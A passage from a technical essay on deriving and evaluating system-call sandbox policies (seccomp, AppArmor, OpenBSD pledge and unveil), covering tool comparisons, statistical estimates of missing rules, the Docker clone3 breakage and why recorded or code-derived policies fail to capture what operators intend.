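*Scaling Up* (Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Droidbot on 4,076 pairs. It counted a copy as malicious if at least two antivirus engines flagged it, which gave 2,895 malicious copies and 1,181 others. The policies flagged 1,175 of the malicious copies (about 41%) and 220 of the others (about 19%). The F1 score fell to 0.54, from 0.89 on the earlier 102 pairs.

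One family of adware, gappusin, accounted for most of the misses. The policies failed to detect 1,170 of its 1,337 samples, and the older collection had contained only one gappusin sample. Handrick and colleagues examined 30 samples and found that 29 had changed an existing method, apparently to make the app download a different package. This change required no additional sensitive functions, so the policy already allowed everything the malicious version did, and better test generation would not have helped.

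### Checking doubtful calls at run time

Code analysis can set an outer limit on the policy, and run-time checks can then tighten it. Chestnut's optional second phase adjusts its list before the filter goes into use. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025; first published in a journal in 2022) describes sysverify, a tool that instead keeps checking while the program is in service.

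sysverify derives a list of system calls by analysing the program and its libraries, and seccomp blocks everything outside that list. The tool then marks some of the remaining calls as doubtful. In one mode, these are the calls that the analysis could reach only through an indirect call, where the set of possible targets is likely to be too large. In the other mode, they are the calls that did not occur in 100 recorded runs.

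When a program makes a doubtful call for the first time, a kernel module examines its stack. Each function that calls another leaves a return address there, so the stack shows how execution reached the call. If this chain of functions matches a path found by the analysis, the module allows the call and doesn't check it again. Otherwise it refuses the call, since an intruder may have caused it.

Zhan and colleagues tested 100 programs, 80 of them common utilities such as `ls` and `ps`. The analysis allowed an average of 87 out of 335 system calls per program. About 39 of the 87 were doubtful because of indirect calls, and no program made any of these during the tests. The recorded runs contained only 14 different calls on average. In the second mode, MySQL made seven further calls that needed checking, the most of any program. All the programs worked properly, and running time increased by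 about 1%.

Judging by these numbers, code analysis lists many calls that programs rarely or never make. Zhan and colleagues say that programs may still need some of the 39 calls on rare occasions. sysverify can keep such calls available, whereas a policy based only on recorded runs would refuse them. But once a program has made a doubtful call legitimately, an intruder can make it too without another check. An intruder who controls the entire stack might also forge a matching chain of functions. sysverify requires a kernel module and specially compiled libraries, so it is much harder to deploy than a seccomp filter.

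### Estimating how many rules are missing

After recording 200 runs of `thumbd`, an operator may want to know whether the next run is likely to need a new rule. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, answers this kind of question with a method from ecology. A biologist who sets insect traps in a forest catches common species many times, some rare ones once, and others not at all. The species caught only once give the best evidence of how many remain uncaught. Each recorded run corresponds to a trap, and each rule to a species.

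The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of rules seen in only one run to predict how many new rules the next run will add. Suppose 12 rules each appeared in exactly one of the 200 runs. The average run then contains 12/200 = 0.06 rules that the other 199 lack. If the next run is of the same kind, it should add about 0.06 new rules, or one new rule in roughly 17 runs.

The same result follows from probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that a run uses a particular rule. The chance that the rule is absent from *n* runs and appears in the next is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it appears in exactly one of *n* runs is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is slightly larger than the first. Summed over all rules, this means that the number of once-seen rules, *f*₁, divided by *n* slightly overestimates, on average, the number of new rules to expect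 in the next run. Böhme gives the estimate *f*₁/*n* for tests that each show a single species, and his extrapolation formula for tests that show several gives practically the same result.

The 0.06 is an average number of rules per run, which may differ from the share of runs that need something new. If all 12 rules came from a single run in which someone uploaded a TIFF file, only one run in 200 contained anything unusual. The operator can estimate the share of runs with new behaviour by counting the runs that contain at least one once-seen rule and dividing by the total, which here gives 1/200, or 0.5%.

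The operator should also count rules after generalisation, or every new photograph would look like a missing rule.

Ecologists can also estimate how many species remain unseen. If *Q*₁ rules appeared in exactly one run and *Q*₂ in exactly two, a common lower bound for the number of unseen rules is *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂). With *Q*₁ = 12 and *Q*₂ = 4, the bound is 144/8 = 18. Böhme's extrapolation formula predicts about nine new rules in another 200 runs. This is fewer than the 0.06 × 200 = 12 expected at a constant rate, because new rules appear less often as the recording becomes more complete.

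Such forecasts can be badly wrong early in a recording. In Böhme's tests, a fuzzer had run 70.5% of the statements in an image library after ten minutes. The formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3% because the fuzzer had suddenly found a way into new code. After an hour, forecasts for the next hour were accurate to about 0.1 percentage points. Researchers are still studying how reliable estimates of the total are, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to assess them.

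### Testing a frozen profile

The operator can freeze the finished profile and test it on fresh runs. Suppose `thumbd` completes 300 of them without a denial. If a share *p* of all runs causes a denial, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% for *p* = 1%. A profile that fails in more than 1% of runs would therefore show at least one denial in over 95% of 300-run trials, so 1% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs with a denial.

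For *n* clean runs, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so 300 clean runs give a bound of about 1.5%.

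A bound of 1% may be too weak for a busy server. If the server handles 10,000 runs a day, 100 could fail daily without contradicting the test result. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. If a denial occurs and the operator adds a rule, the count has to start again, because the old runs tested a different profile. Training runs don't count either, since the profile already allows what happened in them.

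The operator also has to notice every denial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none. Similarly, an AppArmor log that shows no denials may omit refusals by explicit `deny` rules. The test also reveals only false denials, not excess permissions.

### When the estimates apply

Both estimates assume that every run, past or future, is an independent draw from the same mix of uses. They allow for rare inputs, such as a TIFF file in one run out of 500. But if TIFF files start arriving only when `thumbd` gets a new customer next month, no count of earlier runs can predict the denials. A new version of the program or a changed setting can also make the estimates wrong, as can an attacker, who deliberately chooses unusual inputs.

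What counts as a run also matters. The operator learns little more from 300 repetitions of the same test suite than from one, and 300 requests from a single user are hardly independent. For `thumbd`, a day of service or a session with a different user might be a better unit, although collecting 300 of them would take longer.

Deliberately varied runs also violate the assumption. BEACON's eight workloads are not a random sample of customer use, and a fuzzer tries strange inputs far more often than users would. Böhme notes that his estimates apply only to the inputs a particular fuzzer can generate, and that a fuzzer that learns from earlier results changes the probabilities as it runs. An operator can still use such runs to build the profile, but should base the estimates on ordinary use.

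## Judging, deploying and updating a derived policy

Before enforcing a policy, an operator needs evidence that it rarely interferes with legitimate work and that it limits what an intruder could do. A trial without denials can provide the first kind of evidence. Researchers usually report how many calls a policy blocks, how many known kernel flaws it makes unreachable, whether test suites pass, or how well its list of calls matches a recorded trace, but a bad policy can do well on any of these measures.

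### Counting blocked calls

The number of system calls a filter allows depends on which calls are counted. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counts 361 calls that Docker's default filter in version 29.5.2 always allows, or 426 including those it allows only under certain conditions. These numbers don't fit Docker's own count of about 44 blocked calls out of more than 300, because the filter also lists calls for other types of processor, such as `chown32`, which 64-bit Intel programs don't have. Two percentages are comparable only if they refer to the same kernel, processor and starting policy.

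*From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026) surveys tools that generate filters for containers and describes steady progress from 2017 to 2022. But its figures come from each tool's own paper, and it lists standard benchmarks for container security among the open challenges.

A count also treats all calls as equally important. In *System Call Sandboxing*, de Bruin (2024) recorded 24 system calls for `diff`, a program that compares files. A filter that allows only these calls would block 311 of the 335 calls de Bruin counts. Yet the list includes `openat` and `write`, so a hijacked `diff` could overwrite any file its user may change. sysfilter listed 59 calls for the same program, including `socket`, `connect` and `sendto`. A filter based on that list would still block 276 calls, but an intruder could also send the user's files to another machine.

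Many programs need `openat`, `write`, `unlink` and `connect`, and blocking 300 other calls does little to limit the damage an intruder can do with these four. That damage depends on which files and addresses the calls can reach.

The operator can test this directly by listing harmful actions and attempting them under the finished policy. For `thumbd`, the list might include reading `/srv/backup/users.db`, deleting an original photograph, connecting to an unknown server and starting a shell. All four should fail, but the handwritten profile would allow the connection to the unknown server.

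### Counting known kernel flaws

Thévenon and colleagues checked B-Side's lists against 36 known kernel flaws. Filters built from the lists would have protected about 90% of the Debian programs, averaged across the flaws. Flaws in rare calls raise this average. The filters would have protected every program against 16 flaws, but only 54% of programs against three flaws in `setsockopt`, a common networking call.

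The results also depend on the rule for counting a program as protected. One of the 36 flaws involves `execve` and `execveat`, and the paper counts all programs as protected from it. For another flaw, which involves only `execve`, it counts 61%. The paper seems to count a program as protected from the first flaw if the filter blocks either call. But the faulty code runs when the kernel loads a new program, so `execve` alone is enough to reach it, and the true share of protected programs can't be higher than 61%.

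Known flaws are also an uncertain guide to future ones. Before April 2026, a score based on known flaws would not have counted blocking the AF_ALG sockets used to exploit the Copy Fail flaw.

Some researchers count published attack programs instead. Rossi and colleagues chose 17 calls that injected code often uses and checked them for nine servers. A single filter blocked them in 56% of cases, and a filter specialised for serving requests blocked them in 73%. Attacks that need only common calls remain a problem. Baviskar and colleagues cite a study that found that matching sequences of calls could stop 60% to 86% of the exploits that Confine's filters let through.

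### Test suites and traces

Passing a test suite is evidence against false denials, but only for the features the suite covers. Research on debloating, the removal of unneeded code, has the same difficulty. *SoK* (2024), a survey of that field, reports that researchers check correctness mainly with test cases and fuzzing. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (2026) objects that such checks can't go beyond what the tests cover, and instead compares the tools' output with manually prepared versions of the programs. Abhaya's policies were similarly compared with those OpenBSD developers wrote by hand, although some of the handwritten policies turned out to be wrong.

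A passed suite also can't reveal excess permissions. Scoring a list against the calls recorded during the suite, as Thévenon and colleagues did, is meant to reveal them, but it counts untested calls as errors. Suppose `thumbd` legitimately needs 60 calls and its tests trigger 45 of them:

| List | Needed calls missing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 calls it needs | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
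| The 45 recorded calls | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 44 of the recorded calls | 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A tool that copies the trace gets a perfect score, even though the only list without false denials gets the lowest. Recorded calls that are missing from a list are still worth investigating, but calls on the list that were never recorded need a separate check, such as reading the code that makes them.

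A program may also work without some of the calls it makes. *Loupe* (Lefeuvre, Gain and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that helps developers of new operating systems decide which calls to implement first. The tool runs a program repeatedly and interferes with one call at a time, either returning a "not implemented" error or reporting success without doing anything. Redis needed only 42 working calls to pass its test suite and 20 to run a benchmark, whereas code analysis lists more than 100.

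An operator can't simply adopt the list of 42, because a filter that falsely reports success is dangerous. For instance, a program could continue as if it had given up administrator rights when it still has them. But the operator can try refusing a doubtful call with an error and see whether the program still works.

### Independent comparisons

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) independently tested ten debloating tools on 20 programs. For programs of medium or high complexity, only 22% of attempts produced a passable result, and the tools typically did not significantly improve security.

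For system-call policies, three bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology offer small comparisons. In the first, van der Mark (2024), in *An analysis of system call set extraction tools on configurable Linux binaries*, tested three tools on BusyBox, a single program that contains small versions of many Linux utilities. The table shows how many calls each tool listed for three builds:

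| BusyBox build | Chestnut, binary version | sysfilter, without symbols | sysfilter, with symbols | Confine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 58 | 46 | 62 | 146 |
| Default | 156 | 50 | 173 | 231 |
| Nearly all features | 178 | failed | 47 | 237 |

Confine's lists are long partly because it analyses everything that runs in the container. Sysfilter's list for the default build fell from 173 calls to 50 when symbols were removed. It should have grown, because removing symbols doesn't change what a program does but lets sysfilter rule out less code. With symbols, the build with nearly all features surprisingly got a much shorter list than the default build. Both short lists are probably incomplete. The second may be short because turning on nearly every option produced a statically linked file, which sysfilter doesn't support.

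van der Mark treats the shorter list as the better one and concludes that sysfilter outperforms Chestnut on files without symbols. The thesis didn't test any of the lists by enforcing them. Running a few BusyBox utilities under the 50-call filter could have shown whether it was usable.

The second thesis did enforce its lists. Khartskhaev (2024), in *System Call Sandboxing*, compared recording with two code analysers, Chestnut's binary version and Callander, and ran four programs under the results:

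| Program | Recording | Callander | Chestnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello World" in assembly | 2, works | 5, works | 2, works |
| "Hello World" in C | 18, works | 42, works | 154, works |
| `ls` | 39, works | 77, works | 266, can't show file properties |
| Openbox, a window manager | 59, can't start applications | 149, errors when using applications | 287, doesn't start |

Chestnut's filter for `ls` allowed 266 calls and still broke the program, while the recorded list needed only 39 for it to work. The tools can't be ranked fairly from these figures, however. Khartskhaev had to modify Chestnut to make it run and probably introduced a bug, since Chestnut's developers reported 39 calls for `ls`. Callander also ran on a different Linux distribution from the other tools.

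Openbox couldn't start applications even under a filter built from a recording of its own system calls. Khartskhaev suspects the sandbox program that enforced the filter, but the recording is a likelier cause. The published `strace` command lacks the `-f` option, so it didn't record the system calls of child processes, although the filter applies to them too. The error message also concerns a child process.

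The third thesis, by de Bruin, compared recording with sysfilter on `diff` and SSH, the remote login software. For SSH, recording found 20 calls that sysfilter missed, but the recordings covered both the client and the server, while sysfilter analysed only the client. For `diff`, the text names four calls as missed by sysfilter, but the appendix includes them in sysfilter's list.

The loader typically makes those four calls before the program's own code starts, so a filter installed after that point may not need them. Rossi and colleagues found a similar difference between `strace` and SysComb. SysComb starts recording later and produced shorter lists, but the servers still passed their test suites under those lists. Two correct lists can therefore differ just because they start at different points in the program's execution.

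### Responding to a violation

According to Rossi and colleagues, logging forbidden calls is suitable while developers are still adjusting a filter, because the program continues as usual. Returning an error suits services that must stay available, since the program can recover. Killing the process ensures that it stops after a violation.

Returning an error for a denied call can cause damage that nobody notices at first. If a database ignores a failed `fsync`, it may report data as saved when it isn't. Killing the process makes a false denial obvious, but then anyone who can trigger a rare legitimate call missing from the policy can crash the service. Seccomp allows a different response for each call, so the operator of `thumbd` could return an error for most unlisted calls and kill the process if it tries `ptrace`, which it never needs.

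The error that a policy returns for a blocked call also matters. `EPERM` means that the program lacks permission, while `ENOSYS` means that the kernel doesn't have the call. Programs often react to `ENOSYS` by trying an older call.

### From logging to enforcement

A cautious rollout could go like this:

1. Freeze the policy and note the versions of the program, its libraries, the kernel and the tool.
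2. Run the program's tests and the list of harmful actions with the policy enforced on a test machine.
3. Log violations on live machines without blocking them, and keep the old policy in force. With seccomp, the operator can install a strict filter that only logs alongside a broader one that blocks.
4. Find out the cause of each logged event before adding a rule. It may be a missing permission, an unwanted feature or an attack.
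5. Once enough fresh runs have produced no unexplained events, enforce the policy on a few machines, returning errors.
6. Extend it to the other machines, keep the logs, and prepare a quick way back to the old policy.

Logging can't replace step 5, because a program may behave differently when a call fails. If `thumbd` tries a new call and gets an error, it may fall back on an older one that never appeared in the log. If the policy refuses the older call too, only enforcement will reveal the problem.

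### How a library update broke containers

A policy can also stop working after months of service. In 2021, programs in Docker containers suddenly couldn't start threads, the parallel strands of work within a process. The cause was `clone3`, a newer version of the call `clone`, which creates processes and threads. Developers pieced together what had happened in a discussion started by Weimer (2021), in *RFC*, on the mailing list of the C library glibc:

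1. Linux 5.3 had added `clone3` as call number 435. It takes its options in a block of memory, where a seccomp filter can't read them.
2. Docker's default filter had no rule for `clone3`. Docker normally refused unlisted calls with `EPERM`.
3. runc, the program that starts containers for Docker, made an exception. If a call's number was higher than any in the filter, runc assumed that the call was newer than the filter and returned `ENOSYS`.
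4. An update to Docker's filter added rules for some newer calls, including `close_range`, number 436. Now `clone3` was no longer above the highest number, so the answer changed to `EPERM`. This did no harm while programs still used `clone`.
5. glibc 2.34 began to try `clone3` first. It would have switched to `clone` after `ENOSYS`, but it treated `EPERM` as a final refusal.

dimstar, in *[Build 20210917][glibc2.34] docker blocks clone3 syscall*, reported that the affected program on openSUSE stopped with the message "Operation not permitted", which does not identify the filter as the cause.

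Even the exact trigger was hard to establish. Weimer suspected `close_range` or another recent addition, while a developer commenting on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, suspected `faccessat2`. The library libseccomp, which translates call names into numbers, also complicated the search. A name in the policy takes effect only once the installed version of libseccomp supports it, so updating the library can change the response to other calls even though nobody has edited the policy.

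The change that Docker's developers discuss in GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp* makes the filter return `ENOSYS` for `clone3`. glibc then falls back to `clone`, whose options the filter can check. Until the fix arrived in Docker 20.10.10, some users turned off the seccomp filter entirely to get their containers working, so a single false denial led them to lose all of its protection.

Szabolcs Nagy, another participant in the discussion, argued that filters should return `ENOSYS` unless the user asks for something else. Aleksa Sarai, who had written runc's rule, agreed that this would have been the better design from the start, but existing filters relied on `EPERM`. A proposal on GitHub would let each policy record the newest system call known when it was written, so that runc wouldn't have to guess it. The identity-management project FreeIPA changed the default in its test filter to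 `ENOSYS`, according to FreeIPA's *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container*.

A derived filter is even more vulnerable to such an update because it fits one version of the program and its libraries. A filter derived for `thumbd` with an older glibc would list `clone` but not `clone3`. After the update, `thumbd` would still work if the filter returned `ENOSYS` for `clone3`, but it would fail to start threads if the filter returned `EPERM`. If the filter killed the process, as sysfilter's sample filter does, `thumbd` would die as soon as it tried to start a thread.

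A policy recorded on a new system can also fail on an older one. The recording may contain `clone3` but not `clone`. On a kernel older than 5.3, which lacks `clone3`, the program would fall back on `clone`, and the filter would refuse it.

### When to derive the policy again

The `clone3` case suggests which changes an operator should watch for:

| Change | What can go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
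| New version of the program, a library or the container image | The same feature uses different calls | Derive the policy again |
| New or older kernel | The program switches to a newer call or falls back on an older one | Record again, or retest a policy derived from code |
| New runc or libseccomp | The same policy file produces a different filter | Compare the responses to all calls, then retest |
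| Different type of processor | Call numbers and error codes differ | Derive the policy again |
| New settings, plugins or kinds of input | The program runs code that it didn't run before | Derive the policy again or extend the recording |

Even an error code can tie a policy to one type of processor. `ENOSYS` is 38 on most processors but 89 on MIPS, so Docker's developers needed separate rules to save the `clone3` fix in a portable file.

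The Launchpad commenter suggested a tool that automatically prints any changes in the set of calls a policy refuses with `EPERM`. An operator could also print changes in the set of allowed calls after every derivation. If `connect` appears in that set after a minor update to a program that never used the network, the operator should find out why before deploying the new policy.

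## Why a derived policy does not state what was intended

Whether `connect` belongs in a program's policy depends on what the program is for. Provos defines a good policy as one that allows only what the program's intended functionality needs. He writes that someone could, in principle, construct such a policy by listing every action the program needs to execute correctly. A training run instead lists the actions the program performed. It is safe to assume that the program needs those actions only under certain conditions, and no one can confirm from the recording that those conditions hold.

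### Three conditions

A policy that permits whatever the recording contains meets Provos's definition only if:

- (a) the operator wanted everything that the program did during the recording;
- (b) the program did everything that the operator wants it to be able to do, or generalisation covers the rest;
- (c) whether an operation is wanted depends only on what a rule can see, such as the call, the path or the address.

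Even together, these conditions don't guarantee a good policy, because generalisation can add operations that nobody wanted, as `/srv/**` would have done for `thumbd`.

Suppose a program called `nightcopy` uploads the documents in `/srv/docs` to a backup server every night. Its operator records it for 30 nights in AppArmor's complain mode, then writes a profile that allows every logged event.

On one of those nights, `nightcopy` read `/home/lena/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a private key that an employee, Lena, uses to log in to other machines. She had left a symbolic link to her home directory in `/srv/docs`, and `nightcopy` followed it. She removed the link the next day, but the profile still lets `nightcopy` read the key, so an intruder who hijacks the program can steal it. The operator didn't want the key in the backup, but Provos's assumption that the program and its data are benign doesn't exclude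 this case, because neither the program nor the link was malicious.

Nobody restored a file during the 30 nights. Restoring one requires `nightcopy` to write to `/srv/docs`, and no sensible generalisation turns permission to read into permission to write. The first restore will therefore fail, probably just after a disk has failed. Testing the profile on fresh runs wouldn't help much, since backups could run for 300 nights without a denial even if nobody could restore them.

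`nightcopy` reads the server's address from a settings file, so it would make the same calls as usual if it sent the documents to a stranger's server. A seccomp filter can't check the address. AppArmor can on some systems, but if the company rents space from a large storage provider, its account and a stranger's may share an address. The account name is then sent inside an encrypted connection, where a rule about system calls or paths can't check it.

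If a policy's rules cannot distinguish a wanted operation from an unwanted one, every possible policy, even a handwritten one, handles at least one of them wrongly. Provos acknowledges this limit. A login service may give a process extra privileges after a correct password but not after a wrong one, and system calls alone don't show which password was entered. A tool that sees only system calls can still enforce a blanket rule, such as never letting the administrator log in, because the rule doesn't depend on what happened inside the program. Provos also notes that an intruder can do damage with a program's "innate functionality" even under a correct policy, and he relies on logs to reveal that damage.

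A better recorder wouldn't solve the problem of the key. Two companies could run `nightcopy` with identical files and settings and get identical recordings, even though one wants its employees' keys in the backup so that it can rebuild a lost machine completely and the other forbids copying keys. A tool whose only input is the recording has to give both companies the same profile, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Reading the program's code instead wouldn't help, because both companies run the same code.

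### What reachable code includes

Code analysis does solve the problem of the restore. The function that restores files is in the program, so a filter derived from the code allows its calls even if nobody has ever used it. But the code can also contain things that nobody wants the program to do:

- A bug, such as following links out of the directory that `nightcopy` is meant to copy.
- A leftover. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008), in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, give the example of debugging access that someone forgot to disable. Normal operation never uses it, but an attacker can.
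- A function that somebody planted, for instance in an update to a library.

If the program can reach a planted function, the analysis adds that function's system calls to the allowed list. An operator has to derive the policy again after an update to avoid false denials, but this also permits the calls made by any planted code the program can reach. Comparing the new list with the old one reveals the planted code only if it makes a call that wasn't already on the list.

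DeMarinis and colleagues nevertheless describe sysfilter's result as the "developer-intended" system calls, or more exactly as a tight over-approximation of them. This is reasonable shorthand in their setting, where the concern is an intruder who corrupts a program's memory and makes it do things that its own code never would. They also explicitly assume that the program has no malicious components, so the calls in the code come from developers and any others come from the intruder.

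The term "developer-intended" claims too much if taken literally. The developer of `/bin/false` probably didn't intend all 40 calls on sysfilter's list for it, and developers don't intend their bugs. They may also intend more than the operator wants. DeMarinis and colleagues themselves criticise "feature creep", noting that `/bin/true` had no code in its first version but about 2,300 lines by 2012. A list of developer-intended calls includes the calls those additions need.

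sysfilter's lists justify a firm conclusion in only one direction. If no reachable code makes a call, the program doesn't need it, and the operator can block it. (This assumes that the analysis missed nothing and that the program doesn't start others.) If reachable code does make a call, it doesn't follow that the operator should allow it.

### The case for learning what is normal

Writing down the intention first may be no better if nobody can do it correctly. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) argue in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* that traditional security assumes people can specify policies, implement programs and configure systems correctly, and that none of these assumptions holds in practice. Vendors, administrators and users keep changing the system, and a written specification is prone to the same kinds of error as the program. They therefore treat the program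 as a black box and infer its intended role from its normal behaviour.

Their method slides a window along a trace of system calls and stores every short sequence it finds. With a window of three, the trace `open`, `read`, `mmap`, `mmap`, `open` gives the sequences `open`–`read`–`mmap`, `read`–`mmap`–`mmap` and `mmap`–`mmap`–`open`. In later runs, any sequence that isn't in the stored set counts as an anomaly. Hofmeyr and colleagues used a window of ten. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million calls but only 1,318 different sequences. They then tried five successful intrusions against three programs. All five produced sequences outside the stored sets, although one produced only seven.

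This is decent evidence that learned behaviour helps to detect intrusions, but much weaker evidence that anyone can infer a program's purpose from it. The researchers also recorded the printing program `lpr` at MIT and at the University of New Mexico. Both sites ran the same version on the same operating system, presumably for the same purpose, but the two stored sets had only 141 sequences in common, 29% of MIT's set and 40% of New Mexico's. The sets apparently depended heavily on how people at each site printed. Forrest and colleagues regard this diversity as an advantage, because an attack that works at one site may stand out at another.

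Hofmeyr and colleagues also had to use their own knowledge of what `lpr` is for. In one test, they learned from the first 700 print jobs at MIT and checked the remaining 2,066, which gave six false alarms. Three occurred because the file `/dev/printer` was missing, and three because someone had printed a file through a symbolic link. They sensibly decided that the three for the missing file weren't really false, since the jobs had probably never printed and an administrator would want to know. They couldn't have decided this from the sequences alone.

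Learning also depends on a recording free of attacks. For `lpr`, the researchers knew of only one attack, which required 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, so they could be confident that it hadn't occurred. They acknowledge that ruling out attacks will usually be harder.

Their premise about written policies is largely right, and the errors that Abhaya's developers found in handwritten policies support it. But learned behaviour is a better basis for raising an alarm than for refusing a call, and unfamiliarity alone doesn't justify an immediate refusal. A mistaken alarm wastes some of an administrator's time, whereas a mistaken refusal could stop a company from restoring its documents. The group later took account of this. Forrest and colleagues describe pH, a Linux kernel extension that delayed unusual calls instead of blocking them. A single anomaly caused an imperceptible delay, while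 a cluster could hold up a process for hours.

### Is common behaviour correct?

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a tool that monitors programs as they use a programming interface and infers the rules for using it correctly, for example that a program should close every network connection it opens. The tool relies on the assumption that "common behavior is often correct behavior".

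They first show why an assumption of this kind is necessary. The tool receives a sample of the possible ways of using the interface, with no labels, and has to work out which of all the possible uses are correct. Since the sample may include incorrect uses, it is compatible with any set of correct ones, and the tool has no basis for choosing between these sets, as with Lena's key.

Ammons and colleagues show, by a theorem of E. Mark Gold, that the problem is unsolvable in general even if every example is correct and every correct example eventually turns up. Any finite list of examples fits both a small set that contains only those examples and an infinite set that contains many more. An operator choosing between an exact path and a wildcard has the same problem.

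They therefore assume that correct uses are common and errors rare, and their tool discards rare patterns. They tested it on programs for X11, the Unix windowing system. The X11 manual requires a program that claims the current selection, such as text to be copied, to pass on the time of the event that led to the claim. The tool didn't find this rule when it learned from all the programs at once, because several of them violated it.

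An expert then went through 16 of the programs one at a time and removed the faulty recordings. After accepting the first, the expert compared each of the others with the rule learned so far. Four matched and 11 didn't:

| Reason for the mismatch | Programs |
|---|---|
| The program was correct, but the learned rule was too narrow | 6 |
| The program broke the manual's rule harmlessly, using selections for its own communication | 3 |
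| The program had a bug | 2 |

The tool treated all 11 as mismatches, so the expert had to sort them. The learned rule then closely matched the one in the manual. The harmless violations also showed that the manual's rule was incomplete.

How often something happened was a useful but imperfect guide to whether it was correct. The final model had 27 states, of which the expert kept 12. The tool's automatic method, which keeps the more likely states, disagreed with the expert on five states. The expert kept three states with likelihoods of 5%, 6% and 9% and removed two with likelihoods of 13% and 20%, so no likelihood cut-off could have reproduced the expert's choice.

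Discarding rare events would remove `nightcopy`'s read of the key, which happened on only one night. But it would also remove a file restore if someone had run one on a single night, and it would keep `thumbd`'s unwanted update check, which happens at every start.

Specification mining can also compare code by different programmers, an advantage that policy recording lacks. *Topic 7*, a set of lecture slides on inferring software properties, recommends observing how several programmers use an interface and taking a vote, because different programmers are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Thirty nights of `nightcopy` recordings all come from the same program, so a mistake in its code can appear in every one.

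### Policies that freeze behaviour

Defenders of mined policies can reply that a policy is useful even if it doesn't express anyone's intention. Zeller (2016), a developer of Boxmate, writes that a mined sandbox protects against unexpected changes in a program's behaviour. Jamrozik (2018) argues that either hidden behaviour appears during mining, where it can do no damage, or the sandbox blocks it afterwards. The rules are also readable, so that people can understand unexpected changes.

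The profile does protect against changes in the program's behaviour. If a new version of `nightcopy` started reading the company's payroll files, the old profile would block it and the operator would find out. But the profile would also block the first restore, because that is a change too. Freezing a program's behaviour makes sense to the extent that the operator was satisfied with it in the first place.

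Jamrozik's argument has two gaps. First, behaviour that appears during mining is harmless only if the mining takes place in isolation and someone then recognises the behaviour as unwanted. Otherwise it becomes part of the policy, as Lena's key did. Second, a program can do harm with operations the policy already allows. Much of the malware that Handrick and colleagues tested used no sensitive functions beyond those in the original app. Forrest and colleagues report that attackers have found ways to make an attack's system calls look normal.

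### Declared policies

A declared policy starts from a person's decision about what the program should be able to do. With OpenBSD's *pledge(2)*, a program declares which groups of operations it "will need in the future". It can later give up groups but can't regain them, and the system normally kills it if it attempts an operation outside the groups it still has.

Linux could also enforce such declarations, which differ from derived policies in where the list of allowed calls comes from. A Linux developer's blog post, *evolution of seccomp* (kees, 2015), points out that pledge uses the same ideas as seccomp with less detail, and that a library could easily sort seccomp's calls into similar groups.

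pledge doesn't restrict which files a program may open. As Beck, in *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD*, remarks, a hijacked Chrome browser "could still go after my ssh keys". OpenBSD therefore added `unveil`, with which a program names the paths it needs and hides the rest. Beck also describes how `nc`, a general-purpose networking tool, starts with a generous pledge and reduces it once it knows which task the user has requested.

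`nightcopy` could do the same. On OpenBSD, after reading its settings and before touching any documents, it might run this code:

```
if (restoring) {
    unveil("/srv/docs", "rwc");
    pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath inet dns", NULL);
} else {
    unveil("/srv/docs", "r");
    pledge("stdio rpath inet dns", NULL);
}
```

The nightly backup may only read documents, but a restore may also write, create and delete them. `inet` allows network connections, and `dns` allows host name lookups. The next table compares the result with the two kinds of derived policy, assuming that the recorded profile has the usual broad network rule.

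| Operation | Wanted | Recorded AppArmor profile | Seccomp filter from code | pledge and unveil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Lena's key | no | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Restore a document | yes | refused | allowed | allowed during a restore |
| Upload to a stranger's server | no | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The declaration handles the key and the restore correctly because the developer knew what a backup program is for. It doesn't limit where the upload can go, since `inet` covers connections to any address.

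Having to declare permissions can also lead developers to change the program. *going full pledge* (Unangst, 2015) gives the example of `patch`, which applies a list of changes to a file. `patch` used to start the text editor `ed` to apply changes in one older format. But `ed` accepts commands that run other programs, so a malicious list of changes could run them too. `patch` tried to filter out such commands, and a flaw in that check led to a security fix. When the developers added pledge, they redesigned `patch` to make the edits itself.

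As Unangst notes, a Systrace policy would probably have let `patch` run `ed`, because the usual approach was to allow whatever a program normally did. A recording would have shown `patch` running `ed`, and code analysis would have found the call that starts it. He also believes an earlier pledge would have prevented the flaw. This is plausible but not certain, because a developer in a hurry could have declared that `patch` needs to start other programs.

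Declared policies also have weaknesses, even when they contain no mistakes. A pledge expresses the developer's intention, which may differ from the operator's, and a malicious developer can declare anything. Even an honest declaration may be broad if the program has many uses. Unangst says that a command shell must be able to start programs and change files, so the developers could do little more than take away its network access. A developer can also arrive at a pledge by adding groups until the program stops crashing. That pledge is really a recording made by hand, and it has the same gaps as other recorded policies.

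### What a reviewer can add

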